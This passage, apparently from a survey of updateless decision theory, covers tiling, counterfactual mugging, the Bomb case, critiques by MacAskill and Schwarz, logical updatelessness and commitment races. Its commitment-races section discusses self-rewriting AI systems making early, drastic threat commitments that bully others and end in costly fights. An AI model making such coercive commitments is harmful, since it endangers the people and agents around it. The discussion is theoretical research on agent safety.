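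Discoveries in logic can undermine step 4. Suppose the agent knows only that 678 × 987, the product from the earlier example, is either 669,186 or 669,168. Omega asks for $100 if it is 669,186, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been 669,168, provided Omega predicted that the agent would hand over the $100. Before doing the multiplication, the agent gives each answer 50 per cent and ranks paying first. Then it works out that the product is 669,186. It has observed nothing new, but if its mathematical intuition module takes in the result, it now ranks refusing first. The earlier agent would have wanted to prevent this change. The proof assumes a fixed set of scores, but an agent that is still learning mathematics can keep its scores fixed only by continuing to use probabilities it knows are wrong.

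### Agents that approve of their successors

Researchers also study this question under the name *tiling*, after the way tiles repeat across a floor. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them sees no reason to change them over time. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) treats tiling and reflective consistency as the same problem, in which a "predecessor" decides whether to modify a "successor", usually the same agent at a later time. The practical aim is to build AI systems that can edit themselves but would not choose to remove their safeguards.

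In early work from 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that act only after proving that an action meets some standard. Ideally, such an agent could approve a successor because the successor will also act only on proofs. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent can't fully trust a successor that uses the same system. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets a basic version of this approval to work by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

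Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, used this observation in March 2025 to prove tiling theorems for UDT, apparently the first published. They first define an agent's *effective policy*, which is its strategy with the self-modification taken out. For example, if a robot would rewire itself with a soldering iron, then under its effective policy it only pretends to use the iron and later behaves as the rewiring would have made it behave.

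The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that two strategies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. So for any strategy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is an equally good one in which it doesn't, and UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the mugging, for example, rewriting oneself to pay has the same expected utility as paying when asked. The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent between the two, but if rewriting itself lowered its expected utility at all, it would prefer not to.

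Demski and his colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation chooses every action and no part of the agent has to trust another. They want theorems that meet what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. UDT1, which Demski and his colleagues call UDT 1.0, suits this aim better because it chooses each action separately.

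UDT1 can also get stuck with actions that fit badly together, and would then want to become UDT1.1. One of the theorems rules this out by assuming that if a strategy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will judge each of its actions to be at least as good too. Demski and his colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their main theorem replaces it with five others:

- A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
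- Imposing a response by self-modification is worth the same as pretending to do so while already having that response.
- The agent expects the result of a calculation that picks the best pair of responses to be worth at least as much as the best pair it can name.
- The agent is certain that UDT1 would choose the same response to the other observation as that calculation.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1's rule, though it may not know what the rule will tell it to do.

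In the proof, fairness implies that rewriting the procedure is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, so it cannot be worth more than the best pair. The agent expects to do at least as well by acting now and leaving the other response to the calculation that finds the best pair. It also believes that UDT1 would choose that same response and that it will follow UDT1, so it expects to lose nothing by leaving its procedure unchanged.

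This theorem barely satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't need to know which response it will choose later, but it must know how good that response will be, or overestimate it. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to form accurate expectations about its own expectations, which is hard with limited computing power. Demski and his colleagues conjecture that a modified form of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, could support a more realistic theorem.

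*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated follow-up with no sign of peer review, claims to make progress on this. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later response by up to some amount ε, and derives that the agent will prefer self-modification by at most ε. If the agent learns from experience in the right way, its average error over time shrinks to zero, although it could still prefer to rewrite itself on rare occasions. The argument initially requires the agent's response to one observation to carry no information about its response to another. This is a severe restriction for UDT1, whose instances often coordinate through links between their responses. The manuscript proposes to drop this requirement either by settling for less than the global optimum or by requiring the agent to explore.

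## Why keep to a strategy once you know it costs you?

A UDT1.1 agent sees no gain in replacing its procedure after an observation, because it still scores strategies as if it had not made that observation. Critics think this is its flaw. In counterfactual mugging, someone who knows that the coin landed heads accepts a sure loss for the sake of a situation they know isn't actual. Anyone who is not already an updateless agent can reasonably ask why they should accept that loss.

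### The Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with higher stakes. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. Her rule was to put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and otherwise leave it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

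CDT and EDT both recommend Right, since the bomb is there whatever you do. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends Left, and so does UDT1.1. To see why, suppose that the simulated you also sees a bomb, and that you would take Left if you found it empty. Let D be the amount in dollars that you would give up to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, the two strategies compare as follows:

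- *Take Left on seeing a bomb.* The predictor nearly always foresees this and plants no bomb, so you pay nothing. Once in 10²⁴ times she errs and you burn. The expected cost is D ÷ 10²⁴.
- *Take Right on seeing a bomb.* The predictor nearly always plants the bomb, and you pay. The expected cost is just under $100.

If D is $10 million, the first strategy costs a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar, and it is better unless D exceeds about 10²⁶ dollars. It would be better even with a much less accurate predictor. With D at $10 million, she only needs to err less than about once in 100,000 times. TDT would also take Left if it treats the bomb as Yudkowsky treats the hitchhiker's rescue, because the presence of the bomb depends on the agent's output. The case is therefore not a problem for updateless theories alone.

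MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know what state the world is in and what outcome each option will have, you should take the option with the best outcome. Taking Left breaks this rule, and he finds the advice to take it worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. To the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, he replies that whatever belongs to your evidence has probability 1 for you, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

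Besides ruling out the choice to burn to death in Bomb, the principle implies that the rescued hitchhiker should not pay the driver, and that a player who sees a million dollars in a transparent box should take the other box too. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has to reject the principle, at least in that form. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) notes that much of the criticism of FDT centres on recommendations like the one in Bomb. Very few academic decision theorists accept FDT, according to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026).

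A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that it doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, your response to a bomb had no effect on the prediction. The bomb then means only that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right.

If the simulation did see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. Suppose you care only about yourself, whichever of the two you are. If you are the simulation, nothing you choose matters to you, and if you are real, taking Left burns you, so you take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking one of the copies as "me". The commenter thought this was a difficulty for people, who plausibly do have such preferences, but not for AI systems, because nobody needs to build them with those preferences.

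### Good agents and good acts

MacAskill suspects that FDT's defenders are answering a different question from the one CDT and EDT address. He understands CDT and EDT as *criteria of rightness*, which state what makes a single act right. A *decision procedure* is what someone follows when deciding. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb about openings. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly judge FDT by how well its followers do over their lives, which is a test of decision procedures.

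MacAskill also doubts that FDT would be the best decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in and on what her parent knows. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. When a long-dead predictor has already filled the boxes, he would want her to take one box if he didn't know what was inside, and both if he did. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough heuristics.

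His alternative is *global* CDT, which uses CDT to evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and anything else. This leads to the double verdict on the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It also implies that the hitchhiker's payment is an irrational act that results from a disposition worth having.

MacAskill's remaining objections concern which correlations FDT counts. A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, without running anything like your algorithm. FDT then seems to treat the link between your choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. In Bomb, whether you should take the box with the bomb would then depend on how a dead predictor made her forecast. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a machine runs. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours has none, and omits it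 wherever ours has one, might be computing different answers or writing the same answers differently.

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and found the theory unconvincing, for reasons he gives in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin, and you will never face such a choice again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

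Schwarz argues that "FDT agents do better" is ambiguous. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Among people who stand before two transparent boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more than they would have got from one, whether the second box is full or empty. FDT agents do better only if we also count the better situations they get into. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should count this. But the question of which agent to build is different from the question of what to do now, and the best agent to build varies with the environment.

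In his Procreation case, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose your life is worth 100 without children and 40 with them, and q is the probability that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would fail to exist with probability q, so remaining childless is worth 100(1 − q) under FDT. Under FDT, you should therefore have children if q is above 0.6, and you get 40 instead of the 100 you could have had. As in Dai's tournament, an agent does best by being the exception among agents who follow the theory.

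Schwarz would get the benefits of cooperation by changing what agents want. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent who cares equally about both players' payoffs does better by cooperating, even according to CDT. Someone too proud to give in, even if refusing ruins them, won't pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. His proposal is a good answer to the claim that only FDT can explain why cooperative people prosper, though it doesn't help an agent whose preferences are fixed.

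### Resolve, foresight and binding

Philosophers debated when to stick to a plan long before UDT. A *naive* chooser pays one penny to move Yudkowsky's switch to X and, after noon, another to move it back to Y. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their later preferences and plans around them. They know they will want Y after noon, so they leave the switch at Y and keep both pennies, although they would rather have X. A *resolute* chooser pays one penny for X and then leaves the switch alone.

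Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A sophisticated hitchhiker, who foresees that he won't pay, will look for a costly device to force himself to. A resolute one decides to pay and later does, which saves him the expense of the device. McClennen wanted the plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when he carries it out, since the earlier and later selves both value what coordination saves. UDT demands more. Its agent pays without having resolved to, and pays Omega even though the self who has seen heads gets nothing from the plan. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, argues that even resolute choice brings two functions of a theory of rationality, assessing choices and guiding action, into conflict.

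In the 1980s, David Gauthier argued that if a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators benefits the agent, the acts that express it are rational, even when defecting would benefit them more. Like UDT, this view judges an act by something more general than the act itself. But Gauthier's cooperators benefit because other people can partly see their disposition, which is an ordinary causal advantage. In 1994 he added the condition that carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than if they had never adopted it. The hitchhiker meets this condition, since he is alive and $100 poorer instead of dead. Someone whose threat has failed to deter an attack does not, and neither does someone who has seen heads or who is looking at the bomb.

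Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding oneself", which can mean having extra options that each lead straight to the outcome of some plan, or having extra willpower. Only the first helps someone who always follows standard decision theory, because using willpower to carry out a plan the theory forbids would mean no longer following it.

In his example, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve, one at a time, within two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first ten, she would get 1,023/1,024. No plan of this kind is best, because adding one more piece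 always improves it, so an agent that ranks strategies would have to settle for a nearly best one. Eve learns nothing along the way, and keeping to the plan benefits her in the actual world.

Under Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, agents should act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act, given their initial probabilities, even if they never had a chance to commit. It is the closest of the older theories to UDT, and it also requires paying Omega. Unlike UDT, it keeps the ordinary causal or evidential formula and doesn't treat the agent as a computation that may run in several places.

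### Who gets the benefit?

The usual reply to the critics is that agents who keep to the best strategy predictably do better. In the comments under MacAskill's essay, Demski defined this as having the highest expected utility under the prior of the decision problem. MacAskill objected that this measure gets easy cases wrong. Suppose you expected to like avocado sandwiches better than hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argued that, by your prior, you should still choose avocado. Demski correctly answered that a strategy can depend on what you taste, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" scores higher under the prior than "eat avocado regardless".

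He also compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour. The loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. He added that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that Bomb does this by stating the predictor's error rate, so we should evaluate agents by how they do across everything that could have happened. The comparison defends the strategy well, but a gambler can't take back a lost bet, whereas the person in front of the bomb can still take Right.

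Critics also find the appeal to averages circular, because the average includes outcomes that the agent now knows are not actual, and whether those outcomes should count is the question in dispute. A version of the mugging called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who would pay on both sides gain $9,900 however the coin lands. Agents who consider only the side they have seen, and treat their two responses as independent, refuse on both sides and get nothing. They do worse in the actual world as well as on average. However, an agent that updates can also pay if it treats its two responses as linked, so the example doesn't show that nobody should update.

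*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" ones. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and the claim that the strategy is better depends entirely on the prior. According to the post, a theory could handle all-upside cases without accepting mixed-upside ones, and the two may need different mechanisms. Eve's apple is an all-upside case, and paying Omega is a mixed-upside one.

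Some defenders of FDT deny that it ever turns down a guaranteed payoff. They argue that if the driver is infallible, no one can be safe in the city and refuse to pay, because anyone who would refuse is still in the desert. For fallible predictors, they split the problem into two cases. If the predictor in Bomb is right, people who would take Left find no bomb, so Left is best. If she is wrong, anyone who sees the bomb should take Right. Under the prior, the first case has almost all the weight, but an agent that sees the bomb and is about to take Left has strong evidence that it is in the second. The argument succeeds for perfect predictors, but it doesn't settle Bomb, because the critics refuse to weight the cases by the prior.

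### Four reasons to act as UDT says

Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could persuade someone who wasn't born an updateless agent to act like one. Such a person may have to do things that look bad by their current judgment, and Stastny wants a justification that isn't true by definition. He finds four possible reasons, which cover different cases. Each can be tested under two conditions to see whether it still applies. In the first, the agent faces the mugging without having had a chance to commit. In the second, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even.

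| Reason to pay | With no earlier commitment? | With a mathematical fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A general commitment made in advance | no | yes, if you did not know the fact when you committed |
| Caring about the other possible world | yes, if you think it may exist | hardly, since that world is impossible |
| Suspecting that you are a simulation | yes | unclear |
| Rejecting theories that update | yes | undecided |

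The first reason is that an agent that updates can foresee problems like the mugging and commit now to whatever it would have wanted to commit to. This is the self-rewriting already described for CDT and EDT, and it has the same limits on predictions made before the rewrite. It gives an agent reason to become updateless about what it has yet to learn, but no reason to ignore anything it knew when it committed.

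The second reason needs no commitment. You can pay Omega because you care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails, provided your choice has logical or evidential implications for that world. An ordinary CDT agent can't use this reason, since its choice has no causal influence on that world. Stastny finds it nonsensical to care in the same way about a world in which an even digit is odd.

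You can appeal to the third reason, that you might be Omega's simulation, even if you follow CDT. Stastny lists several complications. A coarse simulation that uses little compute may not choose as you do. Omega might also simulate a version of you that runs the same algorithm but has different goals, and then neither of you has a reason to help the other.

Another difficulty is that, in Bomb, suspecting that one is a simulation doesn't determine which box to take. Suppose the simulation sees the bomb, and a CDT agent cares about the real person and judges whether it is real or simulated by how often each would see a bomb. If it expects to take Right, it is about equally likely to be either, so it takes Right rather than accept a 50 per cent chance of burning to save $100. If it expects to take Left, it is almost certainly the simulation, because a real person would almost never see a bomb,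 so it takes Left. Each plan is therefore stable once the agent expects to follow it.

The fourth reason is that the alternatives seem worse. Theories that update need a view about how likely you are to be one observer rather than another, as the absent-minded driver did, and some combinations of such views with a decision theory lead to guaranteed losses. Stastny thinks this reason provides most of the case for UDT. He doubts that even the first three reasons together would make anyone updateless about mathematical facts they knew from the start. However, UDT has unsettled parts of its own, including the choice of prior.

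### Loyalty to a past self

A proposal from July 2026 keeps the recommendations of FDT but gives up the claim that they are rational choices. Under this proposal, decision theory would study which acts are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how we ought to bind our future selves. Everyone agrees that it is worth committing in advance to refuse a blackmailer who can predict you. It should therefore be worth making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to their past self, who preferred a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to paying for certain.

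This reading doesn't require anyone to influence the past or to believe in other versions of themselves. It also fits some ordinary experience, since people do get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Under the proposal, whether anyone could keep such a commitment when faced with a bomb is an empirical question. Predictions made before the commitment are not considered a problem, because hardly anybody has had a predictor study them closely enough for that to matter.

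Critics could accept most of this. MacAskill already allows that an irrational act can come from a disposition worth having, and Schwarz allows that an engineer might build an agent that refuses to pay blackmailers. But they can still reject the step from a commitment you made to one you would have made. Someone who first hears of such things while looking at the bomb has no past decision to be loyal to, unlike someone who made the general commitment earlier. The case for telling that person to take Left has to rest on something like Meacham's rule, which treats people who never bound themselves as if they had.

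## From which prior, and from what moment, should the strategy be chosen?

If we treat people as if they had bound themselves, we have to say when they supposedly did so and what they believed at the time. UDT1.1 raises the same question, because a strategy is best only relative to a prior, and an agent's beliefs change over its life.

### One agent, two priors

A lopsided prior can make refusing Omega the best strategy, as shown earlier, and with a smaller prize the prior need not be so extreme. Suppose Omega pays $1,000 after tails instead of $10,000, and let h be the prior probability of heads. Compared with refusing, paying is then worth 1,000(1 − h) − 100h:

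| Prior probability of heads | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | $450 |
| 0.90 | $10 |
| 0.95 | −$45 |

The answer reverses at about 91 per cent, so two agents with the same payoffs and decision theory can give Omega opposite answers while each follows its best strategy.

A single agent's beliefs at different times can also favour different strategies. Suppose Omega tosses the coin on Sunday night. On Monday morning a witness who is right 95 per cent of the time tells the agent that it landed heads, and later Omega arrives, confirms this and asks for $100. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $1,000 if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 after hearing "heads" from both the witness and Omega. By the agent's beliefs before the toss, paying gains $1,000 with probability 0.5 and costs $100 with probability 0.475, so it is worth $452.50. By its beliefs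 after talking to the witness, paying is worth −$45. The best strategy therefore depends on whether the agent uses its beliefs from Sunday or Monday, and the rule "choose the best strategy" doesn't specify which.

Most descriptions of the mugging don't discuss this choice. They start after the coin has landed heads, and the reader assumes that the prior probability of heads was 50 per cent. Demski has argued that this step of turning a described situation into a prior deserves study in its own right.

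### Going back to the beginning

One problem with always using the agent's earliest prior is that an agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world must start with a broad prior, which gives some weight to very odd possibilities. In Demski's example, the agent begins with a 50 per cent probability of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose strategy is to update, so a UDT agent born on Earth refuses Omega because of lizards it knows it will never meet. A commenter objected that any Bayesian could start with a similar belief, for example that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that the problem is worse for UDT, whose weights never change with the evidence.

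Demski also asks what happens if Omega comes back every week and demands another $100 for the same toss. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent willing to keep paying. The calculation is the same every week, so UDT1.1 pays for as long as Omega keeps coming. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would begin to feel foolish if they had to keep paying. He considers requiring that an agent eventually act as if it had updated on any given fact, though he does not insist that rationality demands this.

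Another of his suggestions is to treat the agent's heads self and tails self as two parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. One standard bargaining rule maximizes the product of what the two selves end up with:

| Payments | Wealth if tails | Wealth if heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
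| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargainers settle on two payments, whereas maximizing the average would require all five. The rule matches the intuition that one should help the other self up to a point. But Demski concedes that the self who pays gets nothing in return and so has no reason to bargain, unless the deal is part of a larger one.

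### A digit of pi

Omega can also base the mugging on mathematics, as in the earlier example of 678 × 987. This time it asks you to name a very large number n before you know what the game is, and then it looks up the nth digit of pi. Because you choose n, Omega can't have picked a digit it already knew to be even. An even digit counts as heads and an odd one as tails, and the amounts are still $100 and $10,000.

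Then you compute the digit, and it is even. As with the product, a UDT agent will refuse to pay if its mathematical intuition module takes the result into account. *Logical updatelessness* extends UDT's policy of not updating so that it also covers the results of calculations. A logically updateless agent chooses its strategy as if it did not know the results of some of its reasoning, so it still pays.

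It is hard to say how much reasoning the agent should set aside. An agent can list possible observations before it makes any of them, and weigh its strategies by a prior over that list. But it can't weigh strategies before doing any reasoning, because weighing them requires calculation. To score a strategy, the agent has to work out what its world-programs would do, and by the time it has done this well, it may have learned the facts it wanted to set aside.

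It is also hard to keep one fact out while letting others in. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains the difficulty for pi. A universal inductor is a prediction method that favours patterns a short program can produce. The digits of pi are such a pattern, while a sequence that matches pi for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer program. A powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits will therefore predict the later ones correctly, even if nobody has told it that they belong to pi.

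In Dai's turn-by-turn prisoner's dilemma, an agent can do worse by calculating. The second player can simulate the first, but knowing the first player's move removes the correlation between their choices, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 2.

In the original discussion, Nesov suggested that the simulation might not give a definite answer, since the first player's move could depend on the second's. Dai replied that the stronger player can keep simulating until the weaker one runs out of computing time and has to move. Another reader wondered how the weaker player could foresee the defection when it can't simulate its opponent. It may not need a simulation if it can prove that a player who knows its move will defect.

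The second player could have avoided this by deciding to "make the same move as the first player" before running the simulation. If the first player knew that, it would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both would cooperate. The simulation would then do no harm, because the second player would already have decided how to use the result.

### Choosing after a little reasoning

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this into a general method that uses a logical inductor, a program whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. Let n be the total time available and f(n) some much shorter time.

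1. Run the inductor for time f(n).
2. Use its rough probabilities to estimate the expected utility of various policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better probabilities as input and returns an action.
3. Select the policy with the highest estimate.
4. Run the inductor for the full time n, give the results to the selected policy, and do what it returns.

The agent can learn as much as it likes in step 4 because it has already decided how to respond. In the pi game, it pays whenever the digit is too hard to compute in time f(n).

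The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. An agent that first worked out the prediction would take both boxes, and a predictor that had learned this would leave the opaque box empty. But if the agent selects its policy early enough, the predictor can run the same short calculation and respond to the result, so the agent selects one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95 per cent likely, the best policy is to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time, which earns almost $50 more on average than always taking one box.

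A commenter under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018) likewise said that a logically updateless agent commits early in its reasoning so that even predictors with little computing power will know its policy. An agent that thinks for longer before choosing has better beliefs, but fewer predictors can work out its policy.

In another of Demski's cases, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that its code will do so. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never have existed. An agent using the method will plant if it selects its policy before it can tell that it exists. But it can tell that from almost anything it sees or knows about itself, and then refusing seems to have no downside.

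Choosing too early has the opposite fault. In a comment under the post, someone answered the suggestion of choosing "at the very beginning" by saying that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognize such problems or decide sensibly what to do about them. A slower-growing f(n) lets the agent pay in muggings with easier calculations, but also makes it take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it includes no rule for choosing f(n). Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether the agent could use an even shorter burst of reasoning to decide how to use the short one. The length of the shortest burst would still have to be chosen. Demski answered that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about.

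No choice of f(n) seems to help with one problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as an experiment, but crossing is otherwise safe. Demski sketches a proof, which he says he has not checked in detail, that the agent will convince itself never to cross on purpose. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the agent will eventually find the argument against crossing during the short run.

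### Commitment races

With a passive predictor, the agent only has to choose early enough for the predictor to respond to its choice. When other agents are also trying to choose first, each has a reason to choose even earlier. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their acts as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore control those who commit later.

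The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver gets 0 for keeping going when the other swerves, −1 for swerving when the other keeps going, and −10 for a crash. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, the other swerves and the first gets 0. Now suppose each driver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has already done this, and that a driver who waits will have to swerve. Throwing out the wheel then has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with −1 for waiting, so both drivers throw out their wheels and get −10.

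As in Dai's tournament, "first" refers to logical order, not clock time, so an agent's place in the order depends on what it has learned about the others by the time it commits. It can learn about them just by thinking about what they are likely to do, which gives it a reason to stop thinking. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to become updateless as soon as possible.

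He worries especially about AI systems that can rewrite themselves. In his example, two such systems each resolve to punish bullying, but they judge what counts as bullying by different textbook rules for fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose A and B can share $200, but B has no use for more than $100. The Nash rule maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about $133 for A and $67 for B. If A has committed to fight for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B for its Nash share, they will fight over about $33.

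Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might not see this coming, because they are under pressure to commit early, before they have thought enough to be wise, even though all of them would gain if everyone waited. He also argues that AI systems could make more drastic commitments than people can, because they could alter their own code and others could verify that they had. This is his response to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Years earlier he had resolved to be updateless from then on, and he writes that he is now glad he could not commit himself to anything. He presents all this as a possible problem and does not claim to know that it is a big one.

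### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibility at all, which Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish from giving it a low probability. Alice is playing Chicken, with the payoffs above, against a driver who predicts her perfectly and makes his best response. If she would swerve on seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she gets −1. She therefore adopts the strategy of keeping going whatever he does, because he then swerves and she gets 0.

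It has never occurred to her that some drivers are crazy and will keep going whatever she does. Then she sees the other car coming straight at her, and it occurs to her. Let p be the probability that the driver is crazy. Her strategy is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should have planned to swerve if p is above 10 per cent.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps going. An open-minded one asks what value of p she should have started with if she had thought of crazy drivers, then follows the strategy that would have been best from that prior. If Alice decides that p should have been 50 per cent, her old plan is worth −5 and she swerves. If she decides on 5 per cent, the plan is worth −0.5 and she keeps going. If Alice updated, she would swerve in both cases, because a normal driver would have foreseen her plan and swerved, so she would infer that the approaching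 driver is crazy.

Open-mindedness makes Alice easier to manipulate. A normal driver who foresees her reaction can deliberately keep going so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves, which gets her −1 where she could have had 0. She could protect herself by sticking to her old plan whenever revising it would let her be exploited, but that plan is worth −5 under her revised prior of 50 per cent. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would accept the exploitation. They don't specify how an agent should set its revised prior, and Alice's decision depends entirely on that.

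Demski defended a version of the idea in August 2024 with an example in which designers want to give an AI the human prior but can't tell which of two candidates it is. If the AI stayed updateless about that question, it would keep making sacrifices for the wrong candidate. The designers would want it to find out which was right and then use only that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page he edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It lists his November 2025 post *Geometric UDT* among the work on it.

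### Learning or leverage

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that all these proposals face the same trade-off. An agent can use a fact it learns in many situations, but if its later choices depend on that fact, it may stop cooperating with versions of itself for whom the fact is different, and other agents may exploit the dependence. An agent that knew it would need a digit of pi only for one quiz question could compute it for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. The trade-off is hard because agents seldom know in advance which facts will help them and which they will regret learning.

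Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid exploitation by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so other agents could exploit it in the same way. If the decision did not depend on those facts, the agent would be updateless about them.

Soto describes updatelessness as a large bet on the prior. In a game of chicken, a driver who commits to going straight does very well against timid opponents and very badly against others who have made the same commitment. A driver who waits and responds at least avoids the crash. Soto compares agents who commit to gamblers who stake too much on each favourable bet and are outlasted by more cautious ones. He concedes that agents who wait might lose most of what they have to bullies. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems would converge on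 the same high degree of updatelessness, and he expects such systems to have trouble coordinating if their priors differ.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he did not recognize this picture of an agent afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent never has to remain ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. He made an exception for cases where somebody harms themselves to punish the agent for knowing something. His answer works for an agent whose past self had already worked out a response to every fact, including every result of its own reasoning, but a bounded agent has not done that. Dai's second player loses by calculating, although nobody is punishing it, because it had no policy for using the result. Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for maximizing expected value from a given prior, but doubts that agents who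 do this will fare better on average in complicated environments.

He mentions safe Pareto improvements as a partial remedy. These are changes to how agents bargain or fight that leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) is a more optimistic reply. It recommends that an agent, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), avoid simulating the others until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands, like the $33 between A and B, from ending in disaster.

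### Dai's list of puzzles

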